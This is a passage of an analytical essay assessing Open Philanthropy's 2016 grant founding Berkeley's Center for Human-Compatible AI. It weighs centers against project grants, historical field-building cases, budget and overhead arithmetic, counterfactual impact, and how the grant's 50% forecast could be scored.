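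The two grants differ just as much in how Open Philanthropy evaluated them. For MIRI, it commissioned reviews of individual papers and published several of them. For CHAI, it described several conversations with Russell but no technical review. It could justify the difference by noting that conferences and journals had been reviewing Russell's work for thirty years, while few academics had looked at MIRI's. Those reviews covered technical quality, but Open Philanthropy had also asked whether MIRI's work was relevant to reducing the risks, which journal referees don't check. The best evidence that Russell's work was relevant is that Amodei and Steinhardt had already listed learning values among the promising areas.

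Open Philanthropy funded both a respected professor and a specialist group, and the gap between their grants soon narrowed. CHAI's grant was $1.1 million a year, more than twice MIRI's. But Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, this time with a special committee as the investigator, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019).

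### Relying on one professor

Open Philanthropy thought that supporting Russell's work in general was likely to do good. That argument depends on Russell himself, so it would be much weaker if he fell ill, changed his mind or left. The funder could point to the seven other professors, such as Selman, who was already known for his interest in the long-term effects of AI, but they all had their own research groups and could have gone back to them. If CHAI had depended too heavily on Russell, it would have shrunk whenever he stepped back, and no other senior member would have raised money or recruited students for it. The funder was satisfied enough to renew its support in January 2021, with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

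Russell's time was also limited, because he had a textbook to revise, sat on the advisory boards of two organizations concerned with catastrophic risk and was campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy didn't publish how much of his time the center would get, whereas MIRI's researchers worked only on AI safety. The usual reply is that a center's leader mainly has to recruit good people and supervise them, and that students and postdocs do most of the research. Open Philanthropy also valued Russell's public speaking. If he had given the center too little attention, the signs would have been unfilled positions, or students whose value alignment research was really supervised by someone else and only carried the center's name.

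Russell's authority might also have carried little weight with deep-learning researchers. His reputation rested largely on a broad textbook and on research into how rational agents reason and decide. By 2016 deep learning was producing many of the most striking results, and a young researcher who trained neural networks could respect the textbook and still ignore Russell's opinion on what to study next. There is some evidence against this worry. Russell and his co-authors thanked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for feedback on the research priorities, though feedback doesn't imply agreement. CHAI's founders also included Pieter Abbeel, who worked on deep reinforcement learning. If the worry was justified, people who had learned AI from Russell's book would have come to his talks, but deep-learning groups would never have cited or tested the center's methods.

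The hardest thing to judge is whether a reputation predicts useful research. Mitchell had a comparable reputation and thought the problem could wait for decades, so eminence alone is a poor guide to who will work on the right thing. Open Philanthropy had more specific evidence about Russell, who had helped to create the method that the center proposed to develop. But professors have a strong reason to keep believing in methods they helped to create, and their students learn to see the problem in those terms. Open Philanthropy addressed this problem at MIRI by sending the papers to people who had no stake in them. Without a similar check, CHAI could have pursued an unhelpful method for years without anyone noticing, with conferences accepting its papers on inverse reinforcement learning while the people building the most capable systems found no use for them.

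## Choosing a new center over project grants

Open Philanthropy could have paid for Russell's work without founding a center. He already had students and research grants, and a larger grant to his own group would have kept them working on value alignment. Open Philanthropy's staff didn't publish a comparison of the ways to spend the money, but by 2017 it had tried or was planning all the obvious ones, which gives some experience to judge them by.

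### The forms the money could have taken

A funder can hold a competition where researchers propose projects and expert reviewers pick the best. This brings in people the funder has never met and covers many lines of research at once. But projects end after a few years, and then a professor may go back to whatever other funders will pay for. Applicants can also describe work they already planned to do in the language of the call for proposals.

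Fellowships pay PhD students directly, which lets them choose a subject their professor has no grant for. In his 2017 talk, Dewey said he hoped to offer a fellowship that fall, and he expected many of the good ideas to come from students who started thinking about the problems early. But fellows still need supervisors who understand the subject, and in 2016 there were very few. Without such supervisors, the funder will probably pay for ordinary machine-learning PhDs.

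A grant to an existing laboratory takes effect quickly, because the lab already has people, equipment and a reputation. Open Philanthropy made such a grant in 2016, giving $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms. But researchers in a successful lab already have plenty of work they like, so they may treat safety as a side project.

An independent institute such as MIRI can have its whole staff work on the funder's problem, since they don't teach or answer to a university department. But it can't award PhDs, and its staff can easily lose touch with mainstream researchers.

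A new university center costs more than most project grants and starts more slowly. In return, the funder gets several professors, their students and postdocs, and a shared name that can outlast any one project. The funder also has more difficulty withdrawing if the research disappoints, because by then people's jobs and degrees depend on the center.

Dewey described starting a field as a chicken-and-egg problem. A field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. A center brings in professors and students together and can run workshops, which is probably the best argument for starting with one. This argument also implies that fellowships become more useful later, when students have somewhere to take them.

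Open Philanthropy could make more than one kind of grant, and CHAI received half of the roughly $11 million it recommended for AI in 2016. The rest went mostly to the Montreal lab and to existing organizations, including about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky described the aim as creating more places for technical safety research in universities, alongside "shovel-ready" grants to existing groups. Open Philanthropy put its largest sum that year into the new center rather than another round of project grants.

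### The Future of Life Institute's competition

Open Philanthropy had helped with an earlier round of project grants. After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute opened a competition for about $6 million of it. Applicants could propose research projects or new centers for policy and forecasting, and nearly 300 applied. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel. Howie Lempel, then Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, helped with logistics and budgets.

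After reading the first-round proposals, Lempel and Amodei thought that $6 million would leave promising ones unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to add at least $1 million. In late June, its staff attended the panel's final meeting and calculated that $1,186,000 would pay for every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

Part of the shortage came from the terms of Musk's gift, which the institute had to pay out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project costing $100,000 would use $100,000 of the first year's money and leave $100,000 unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's money didn't have this restriction. Lempel also helped about ten applicants rearrange their budgets to fit the three years.

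According to the Future of Life Institute's 2016 annual report, *Making a Difference*, 37 teams shared $7.1 million. Russell won a grant for a project on learning what people prefer from their behavior. Other teams worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI, and on human control of weapons. Oxford and Cambridge got a joint center for AI policy. Open Philanthropy thought the field was too young for anyone to know which directions would matter, so it was pleased with this breadth, which is much greater than a center under one professor offers.

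Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports how staff judged the projects after a year and a half. Dewey thought four of the 37 were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. Together, these 13 made up about a third of the projects. The others included six policy projects and eight grants to people in the effective altruism community, and staff suspected that much of this work would have happened anyway.

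A third is a good rate for hits-based giving. But the staff had little confidence in these judgments, because they hadn't evaluated the projects in depth and Dewey had helped the institute run the competition he was now judging.

Open Philanthropy's staff also estimated what its $1,186,000 had achieved. The money funded about eight projects that had been below the cut, at roughly $150,000 each, though the panel might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. Judging by the first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy thought it had probably contributed little to the competition's wider benefits, such as making safety research look more legitimate, because the competition would have gone ahead without its money.

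The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from its grantees and 87 workshops they had organized or taken part in, but the grants paid for only 15 of the workshops.

The biggest lesson was about relabeling, where researchers propose work that nominally addresses safety but continue with what they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about such proposals. The institute's list of AI safety publications has a possible example, a 2016 paper in which Russell and Aijun Bai grouped similar situations together so that a planning algorithm could look further ahead. That makes an agent more capable, but it's hard to see how it makes one safer. Other papers on the list have a much clearer link to safety, such as one by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on machines that learn by reward without being swayed by people interrupting them. But founding a center doesn't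 solve the problem of relabeling, because the professor still chooses the topics.

The small size of the grants limited the competition even more. Many projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. The institute had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. It also capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for general costs, at 15%, and some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought tight budgets might be one reason, and might also help explain why the winning projects included so little deep learning. If so, the competition failed to reach some of the researchers who mattered most to a funder worried about the next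 20 years.

The institute also had to pay out its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for professors to plan their hiring and build a group. Russell had won one of the grants, but he wouldn't have announced a center without substantial new money.

A funder could avoid most of these faults by running a competition with bigger budgets, longer terms and clearer rules. Open Philanthropy didn't give up on competitions, and most of its later $100,000 grant to the institute was for organizing another call for proposals. The staff time a competition takes is harder to avoid. Lempel thought that Open Philanthropy's part in the competition had been worth the money, but he was less sure that it had been worth the substantial time he had spent on it. Dewey also came to prefer long conversations with professors, because the problems that interested Open Philanthropy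 were unusual and hard to explain. A call for proposals explains them in a few pages to people who are looking for money, so some relabeling is likely.

### Three reasons for a center

On the grant page, Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for wanting the center, starting with easier entry for curious researchers. In 2016, students struggled to find anyone to talk to about AI safety. A center gives them seminars and colleagues who have already chosen the field, and it gives postdocs safety jobs to apply for. Project grants do little of this, since each pays one team to do one thing. But a center mostly helps people who are already nearby or willing to move, while a competition is open to researchers anywhere. A center's effect on entry is also hard to check afterward, because nobody can count how many of its students would have found their way to AI safety without it.

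Open Philanthropy also thought that researchers already focused on safety could spend more time on it and do better work. This is a good reason to fund Russell, but not a particularly good one to found a center. A five-year grant to his own group would have freed as much of his time, and he would have spent less of it on hiring and administration. The argument is stronger for his co-founders, some of whom might have done little safety work without a shared institution.

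The remaining reason was AI safety's standing within machine learning. Here a center does have an advantage, because it is more visible than 37 scattered projects, and a department that hosts one has publicly accepted the subject as worth studying. The danger is that professors elsewhere come to see safety as CHAI's job and feel no need to work on it themselves. The subject would have gained real standing if groups with no connection to CHAI had taken up its problems and found their own funding.

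### Fields that philanthropists helped to build

Open Philanthropy also cited its impression, from a historical investigation still in progress, that founding new academic centers was "a very common part" of successful philanthropic efforts to build fields. Luke Muehlhauser, the staff member doing the research, published it as *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* in April 2017, eight months after the grant. He looked for well-sourced cases that resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016, then read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories.

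Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. In the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions, and foundations funded places where they could work on them full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969. The Kennedy Foundation gave Georgetown University $1.35 million to establish a bioethics institute, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that funders spent $10–20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s.

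Bioethics is the most encouraging case for a funder considering CHAI. It involved a few million dollars, a neglected subject and a new institute at a good university. But the Hastings Center, which came first, was independent of any university. Muehlhauser also thought that the funders "got lucky". The historian Robert Baker, whom he quotes at length, pointed out that Europe had the same unsettling new treatments, but doctors' organizations there kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. On this account, the American centers succeeded because doctors had left the subject open. Mainstream researchers were likewise ignoring AI safety in 2016, but nobody was asking AI safety researchers for answers as courts and government commissions had asked bioethicists in the 1970s.

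Law and economics, the study of law with the tools of economics, developed in a different order. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Much of its later success came from one energetic professor, Henry Manne, who founded the field's first law-school center and ran economics courses for law professors and federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. In the 1980s, the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programs and centers at leading law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989.

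Those centers helped make an already established subject permanent, while CHAI was supposed to help a new one get started. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relied on, concluded that the successful funders spread their bets, learned from the results and trusted people they knew well. The Berkeley grant was based on trust in a person. A funder that also wanted to spread its bets would make several kinds of grant at once.

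Other cases are less like CHAI. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million in geriatrics, or medical care for older people. It paid for centers, but also for doctoral students, curricula and training for nurses, and some of this work was disappointing. Environmentalism grew largely through small donors and ordinary members, although foundations gave many of its organizations their first money.

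Muehlhauser mainly concludes that most of the obvious methods have been tried and "often work". For academic fields, his list includes workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centers and requests for proposals. The Future of Life Institute had issued a request for proposals. Open Philanthropy had cited Muehlhauser's research in favor of a center, but the finished research supports a center no more than it supports project grants, the main alternative.

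### Testing the historical argument

A more basic problem is that successful fields alone can't show whether centers help. Suppose philanthropists have tried to build 100 fields, 20 of them grew, and 18 of those 20 had a center. If 72 of the 80 fields that stayed small also had one, then 18 of the 90 fields with a center succeeded, as did 2 of the 10 without one. Both rates are 20%, so a center made no difference. If only 8 of the 80 had a center, the rates would be 69% with a center and 3% without. Open Philanthropy's statement about successful fields would be true in both cases, so a funder would also need to know how many of the fields that stayed small had centers.

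Muehlhauser did look at two fields that had grown slowly: cryonics, which freezes people medicine can't save in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, which proposes tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields, who then shut them out. He was very uncertain how much this mattered, since the ideas may not be feasible. Still, it suggests that a young field should stay on good terms with its neighbors, which is an argument for funding a respected professor in a computer science department. But he didn't ask whether the slow fields had lacked centers, so these cases don't provide the missing numbers.

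A proper test would start with a list of young fields drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers would note which fields got a center and which got only project grants, then follow all of them for a few decades. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because universities might have founded their centers in fields that were already taking off. Nobody seems to have run such a test on whole fields.

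*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compared centers with project grants within one field, research on tobacco use funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It compared six centers, which ran 39 main projects between them, with two sets of ordinary project grants on similar subjects. The grants in one set had run for ten years. Those in the other matched the length of the centers' projects, most of which lasted five years.

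| | Papers in year 2 | Papers after 10 years | Papers per project per year | Projects with no papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers (39 projects) | 6 | 579 | 1.66 | 1 |
| Ten-year project grants (21) | 28 | 359 | 1.70 | 0 |
| Shorter project grants (39) | 9 | 251 | 1.01 | 10 |

The centers started slowly but were well ahead by the end, and their papers appeared in journals of about the same standing as those from the grants. Hall and colleagues concluded that centers are more productive overall. But the totals cover 39 center projects and only 21 long grants, and the centers' total includes papers from their pilot projects and shared facilities. Per project, the long grants did as well as the centers. Only the shorter grants lagged, and a quarter of them produced nothing. The benefit may therefore come mostly from steady funding over many years, which a funder can also give to a single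 laboratory.

Papers are also a poor measure of what Open Philanthropy wanted from Berkeley, which was more people in the field. The closest evidence is an unpublished comparison from the late 1980s. Myron Weisfeldt, a cardiologist who took part in it, described it to the committee behind the National Academies' *Evaluation of Center Programs*, a review of research centers at the NIH. Centers for research on heart attacks had published about as much as groups with large project grants on the same subject, but they had done far more to train future academic cardiologists. This fits the case for CHAI, but the committee treated the comparison with caution because the project grants rarely included any money for training, so the centers would be expected to do better on that measure.

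The National Academies committee found that evaluators of research centers seldom use comparison groups. NIH staff had once hoped to measure the effect of their population research centers but gave up. The field was small, and the NIH had given the centers to the best researchers, who then attracted more of the best researchers, so there was nobody left to compare them with. Open Philanthropy had the same problem in 2016, because it picked Russell knowing of no other professor like him. The committee advised judging a center by the goals its funder had set for it, which requires the funder to write those goals down at the start.

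## Setting the amount and the term

Russell estimated that if funding were not a limit, the center would spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy published these estimates alongside its grant, which averages $1,111,110 a year.

| Yearly budget | Share the grant covers | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million (first year, low estimate) | 74% | $0.39 million |
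| $2 million (first year, high estimate) | 56% | $0.89 million |
| $7 million (later) | 16% | $5.89 million |

The center may have been free to spend more than the yearly average at the start, since Open Philanthropy published no payment schedule. But the grant would have run out in under three years at $2 million a year, and in under ten months at $7 million a year. If the budget had risen in equal steps from $1.75 million in the first year to $7 million in the fifth, the grant would have paid for about a quarter of the $21.9 million total. In its written forecast, Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that the center would be spending at least $2 million a year after two years, so its staff must have thought other money might well come in.

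Most of the money would pay for people. If a student or postdoc cost $100,000 a year, which is a guess, the grant would pay for about eleven. By Open Philanthropy's estimate of MIRI's costs, the same money would have paid for three or four researchers there. Berkeley looks cheaper because the university already paid its professors and students don't earn much, but students also take courses and need supervision.

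### Russell's other money

Russell had three other sources of funding for his own research and his students':

- the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research: $1.5 million over ten years;
- the Future of Life Institute: $340,000;
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research for the US military: $280,000.

These add up to $2.12 million, but only half of the Leverhulme money would arrive within five years. That leaves at most $1.37 million, or $274,000 a year. If Russell had put all of it into the center, his budget, including the grant, would have averaged $1.39 million a year, still less than his lowest estimate for the first year.

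Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would. It gave no details, but a professor usually proposes a project to get a research grant, hires students to do it and can't easily move the money to something else. The Future of Life Institute was paying for a particular project on learning preferences. The Leverhulme money was probably for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million center that the trust was founding at Cambridge with a branch at Berkeley.

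TerraSwarm, a research project that funded some of Pieter Abbeel's work, gave a slightly different account two days after CHAI posted its notice. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the Leverhulme and Future of Life Institute grants as additional funding for the center's research. Both accounts can be right if Russell continued the same projects under the center's name. In that case, some of CHAI's work would have happened without Open Philanthropy.

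### The bid to the National Science Foundation

Russell had also applied for an Expeditions grant from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds university research. Open Philanthropy put the grant's value at roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because it would come at least a few months after the January 2017 deadline and the competition was very tough.

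The ten years seem to be a mistake. Under the National Science Foundation's call for proposals, *Expeditions in Computing*, a team could ask for up to $2 million a year for five years. An award of $7 million to $10 million would have been worth $1.4 million to $2 million a year, which is more per year than Open Philanthropy's own grant and nearly enough to run the center in its first year. The ten-year term on the grant page would halve that yearly value.

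Open Philanthropy was right about the odds and the delay, though. The National Science Foundation planned only two to four awards. Teams had to send a ten-page preliminary proposal by May 2, 2016, and only invited teams could submit a full proposal, due January 18, 2017. By August 2016, Russell could therefore have submitted at most the preliminary proposal. The agency told applicants to plan for a start about 19 months after the first deadline, or December 2017.

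Russell doesn't seem to have won. *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing* (Wright, 2018) named the three winners on March 1, 2018, each with $10 million over five years. One was another Berkeley team, led by Ion Stoica, which planned to build AI systems that make secure decisions on live data. The others were a quantum computing project at Chicago and a medical imaging project at Rice. The announcement covers only the winners, so it is unclear whether the NSF rejected Russell's preliminary proposal, rejected a full one or never received one. The outcome fits his 2014 comment to GiveWell that government agencies were unlikely to pay for a full program until there were results to show.

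If Open Philanthropy had waited, it would have lost about a year and a half and then faced the same decision. It couldn't have known this in 2016, but there was a better argument against waiting than the two it gave. Even with the largest possible award, the center would have had $3.1 million a year including Open Philanthropy's money, less than half of what Russell thought it could eventually use. Winning the award could have made the grant less urgent, but was unlikely to make it pointless. A funder still worried about paying for the same thing twice could have committed at once and kept the right to reduce later payments.

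### What Berkeley took in overhead

UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets a one-time fee of 10.5% on research gifts and 5% on other gifts. The current text dates from 2021, but the changes listed for that year don't affect the rates, so the fees were probably the same in August 2016.

Berkeley defines a research gift as one that supports the research of named professors or programs, and that the donor can't take back or demand anything specific in return for. The CHAI grant probably qualified, since *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes the center as supported by gifts from independent donors. Berkeley would then have taken a 10.5% fee of $583,333, leaving $4,972,217, or about $994,000 a year. That is two-thirds of Russell's low estimate for the first year and half of his high one, assuming his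 estimates left out the fee. The center didn't lose all of the fee, since UC Berkeley gives 7.5 of the 10.5 percentage points to the unit that administers the gift.

Open Philanthropy may have chosen $5,555,550 so that about $5 million would reach the research after a 10% fee. The fee would be $555,555, leaving $4,999,995. The staff never explained the amount of the grant.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, caps a university's overhead at 10% of direct costs (the money spent on the project itself) in its *Policy on Indirect Costs*. On a grant of this size, the cap would limit Berkeley to $505,050, about $78,000 less than its standard fee. The policy is undated and may be newer than the grant. In any case, $78,000 over five years wouldn't have made much difference to the center.

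Federal money usually comes with much higher overhead. According to the UC Office of the President's *Background on Rate Agreements*, each campus negotiates rates with the government on the assumption that the university recovers its full costs. If the rate were 50% of direct costs, an NSF award of $10 million would leave $6.7 million for research, and a gift of about $7.4 million would leave the same. Comparing the NSF award with Open Philanthropy's grant dollar for dollar therefore somewhat overstates the award.

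### Would the center have existed anyway?

A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. On what would have happened without this one, Open Philanthropy claimed that Russell wouldn't have planned to announce this kind of center without substantial new money, and that its staff knew of nobody else who would consider giving the center much money in the near future.

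The first claim almost certainly rests on what Russell told Open Philanthropy. Anyone asking for money has a reason to say this, but the budget supports him, because nobody can run a $1.5 million center on $274,000 a year. The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Russell needed new money, but not necessarily from Open Philanthropy, and his NSF bid shows that he was already looking elsewhere. Without a center he would still have had his students and the project on learning preferences, and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had come out before the grant.

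The second claim rests on what the staff already knew, and they described no search for other donors. They were in a good position to know, since Dewey had recently surveyed the field and Musk had turned to OpenAI. Other donors gave to CHAI in later years, but this doesn't refute the claim, which covers only the near future. It is also much easier to give to a center that already has staff and students than to a plan.

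So the grant's effect depends on what would have happened without it over the next few years, which nobody can observe. Suppose, using invented numbers, there was a 50% chance that no center would have started within five years, a 30% chance that one would have started two years late with someone else's money, and a 20% chance that it would have started on time. The expected effect is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.1 years of the center's existence out of five, or 62%. A donor who doubts Open Philanthropy's second claim can raise the last two chances and recalculate the effect.

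The second claim also makes the size of the grant a little puzzling. If no other large donor was likely to appear, a grant that covered only part of the first-year budget might leave the rest unfunded. Yet looking back on 2016, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy could fairly easily have raised its yearly giving further if that had been the goal.

A funder still has good reasons to hold back. New centers often hire more slowly than their founders hope. A professor who gets all their funding from one donor also has little reason to look for a second, and is in trouble if the first loses interest. Open Philanthropy could always add money later, and in 2019 it recommended another $200,000 over two years for CHAI's graduate students and postdocs. It never published its reason for stopping at $1.1 million a year.

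### Why five years

Open Philanthropy said it made a long commitment to help Russell recruit. That partly justifies the length, because a professor who admits a PhD student has to find about five years of funding, and good candidates have other offers. Five years is also an ordinary length for a research center. The NSF's Expeditions ran for five years, as did most of the NIH center projects in Hall and colleagues' comparison.

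But a five-year grant can fund only the first group of students until they finish. If the term began in August 2016, a student who started that fall would finish at about the time the money ran out, while one who started in 2018 would need support until 2023. Russell therefore had to admit most of his students before he knew whether anyone would pay for their last years. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2021, about seven months before the term ended, for another five years.

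A two-year grant would have ended at the date of Open Philanthropy's forecast, and the funder could have stopped funding the center at that point if it was disappointed. But Russell could have offered jobs to postdocs and very little to PhD students. Two years is also barely long enough to hire people and publish their first papers, so Open Philanthropy would have been judging the center mostly on its plans.

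A ten-year grant at the same yearly rate would have cost $11.1 million, about as much as Open Philanthropy recommended for AI in all of 2016. Spreading the actual grant over ten years would have given the center $555,555 a year, about a third of what Russell thought it needed to start. A ten-year grant would have supported a second group of students. It would also have tied Open Philanthropy to one professor's research tastes for a decade, a long time for a funder that saw a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

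Open Philanthropy could also have attached conditions, for example by promising three years and paying for the other two only after a good review. This would have let it stop funding early, but Russell could then have promised students only three years. UC Berkeley also treats money as a research gift only if the donor can't revoke it and sets no contractual requirements. A grant that Open Philanthropy could cancel might have counted as an ordinary sponsored grant, and the two sides would then have had to agree on the overhead.

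A matching condition, such as a dollar for every dollar Russell raised elsewhere, would have tested whether other donors existed. If the staff were right that they didn't, the condition would have left the center without enough money. Five years of unconditional funding was safer for Russell, and Open Philanthropy could still decide whether to renew the grant.

### The grant's share of a year's giving

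The grant made up half of the money Open Philanthropy recommended for AI in 2016, but that share is a little misleading because the grant was meant to last five years. It was about a twentieth of the more than $100 million Open Philanthropy recommended for all causes that year.

Giving so much to one recipient was normal for Open Philanthropy that year. Of the roughly $21 million it recommended in biosecurity, $16 million went to the Center for Health Security, according to Karnofsky. Because Open Philanthropy had few staff, large grants were the quickest way to increase its giving. But the Center for Health Security already existed, and its grant was one of several to organizations the staff knew, while CHAI had only a leader, a list of collaborators and a budget estimate.

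### What the grant page leaves out

Open Philanthropy published no conditions for the grant. The grant probably came with an agreement that set some terms, because Karnofsky explained that a recommendation generally depended on a signed agreement and due diligence. Outsiders don't know whether the agreement required reports or limited what the center could study. Karnofsky also said that this process often took months, so Berkeley may have received the money after August 2016, the date of the recommendation.

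The staff also listed no reservations about CHAI, though they had published a long list about MIRI in the same period. It's hard to believe they had none, since the center depended on one busy professor and nobody had reviewed its research plan. The even odds in the forecast are the only sign of doubt. They may have worried that published criticism would make it harder for Russell to recruit. Berkeley staff reviewed the page before publication, but it isn't known whether they asked for changes.

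Finally, there is no cost-effectiveness estimate, and probably nobody had made one. In his review of the year, Karnofsky wrote that the staff had spent less time than planned on such estimates, and that they applied their framework for choosing between giving now and later "very loosely and informally".

Even a rough estimate would have been useful. Suppose the staff gave CHAI a 10% chance of greatly strengthening the field and, as in the invented example above, thought the grant was responsible for 62% of the center's existence. The grant would then break even if that success was worth about $90 million to the funder ($5.56 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.62)). Without the adjustment for what might have happened anyway, the figure would be $56 million. For a funder that thought a global catastrophe was possible, $90 million isn't much, and most of the disagreement would be about the 10%.

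## Forecasting, checking and renewing

The National Academies committee advised judging a research center by the goals its funder wrote down at the start. The closest thing Open Philanthropy wrote for CHAI was a forecast of a 50% chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisors would think it had a "reasonably good reputation in the field."

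Open Philanthropy began experimenting with numerical forecasts in early 2016 so that staff could later check the accuracy of the predictions behind their decisions, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Two months after the CHAI grant, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that these decisions depended on uncertain judgments about what would happen with and without a grant. The CHAI forecast covers only what would happen with the grant. Staff could not have scored a second forecast of the chance that Berkeley would have had such a center by 2018 anyway, but it would have recorded what they believed.

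### What the staff must have expected

The forecast comes true only if both things happen, so the staff must have thought each at least 50% likely. They must have been more confident about the reputation part, because Russell already had a good reputation and one friendly advisor was enough. If they were 90% sure of that part, they must have put the chance of the spending part between 50% and 60%, because there was at most a 10% chance that the center would spend the money but have a poor reputation. In effect, they thought the center's yearly spending in August 2018 was about as likely to be above $2 million as below it.

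That was ambitious for a grant of this size. If the center had spent $1 million in its first year, $1.5 million in its second and $2 million a year after that, it would have had $3.06 million of the grant left in August 2018 and run out around February 2020, 18 months before the end of the term. So the staff must have thought there was a good chance that Russell would find other money, or that he would spend the grant early and come back for more. They knew of no other likely donor, though his application to the National Science Foundation was still pending.

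Spending is also an odd measure of success. It shows whether Russell could hire and pay people, which was uncertain in 2016, but a center can also reach $2 million by hiring badly. Open Philanthropy had wanted the center to help the field grow, and only the reputation part of the forecast relates to that goal. The funder's own advisors would judge that part. A forecast that ten PhD students would be working mainly on AI safety by August 2018 would have been about as easy to check and much closer to the purpose of the grant.

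### Scoring a 50% forecast

Open Philanthropy later described scoring its forecasts with the Brier score (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

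The CHAI forecast therefore couldn't show whether anyone was a good forecaster, and is useful only as one of many. If staff give a 50% chance to each of a hundred events, about fifty should happen. If only twenty do, staff are too optimistic about their grantees.

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were due. They had scored 382 as true and 361 as false, decided not to assess 115, and had not yet scored the other 487. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Prieto found the forecasts reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the staff said they would. The exception was forecasts of 90% or more, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of them.

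The staff were worse at telling which events would happen. Prieto put their "resolution", which measures this, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Since about half the events happened, the starting score is 0.25, and subtracting 0.037 gives 0.213, so poor calibration added only about 0.004. Prieto explained in 2022 that staff produced most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. There is little reason to think they spent much longer on the CHAI forecast, when the whole practice was an experiment.

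Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how it scored this forecast. Staff usually scored a forecast when they considered renewing the grant, so someone probably looked at this one around January 2021, more than two years after it came due. Prieto warned that forecasters typically scored their own forecasts and might score ambiguous wording in their own favor, and "reasonably good reputation" is very ambiguous.

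By 2022, write-ups typically had three to eight forecasts, about one for every $1 million granted. A grant of CHAI's size would have had five or six. With several forecasts, an outsider could see which parts of the plan the staff doubted, whereas the 50% forecast for CHAI doesn't show whether they were worried about hiring, other donors or something else.

### What CHAI spent and whom it hired

Yearly comparisons of AI safety charities, written for donors, include figures for CHAI from 2018 on. The center wasn't looking for more money in 2017.

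| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not given | $1.45 million |
| 2019 | about $3 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $2.15 million | $1.65 million |
| 2021 | $2.2 million | not given |

If spending rose steadily from 2018 to 2019, CHAI was spending about $1.5 million a year when the forecast came due in August 2018, about a quarter below the $2 million threshold. The center reached the threshold in 2019 but fell back below it in 2020, largely because of the pandemic.

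Counting money that other organizations spent on CHAI's behalf probably would not make the forecast correct. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps university researchers working on risks to humanity's survival, was paying for some work with the center. BERI would have had to spend about $500,000 a year on CHAI to close the gap, but Open Philanthropy's later grant to BERI for this work averaged only $352,500 a year.

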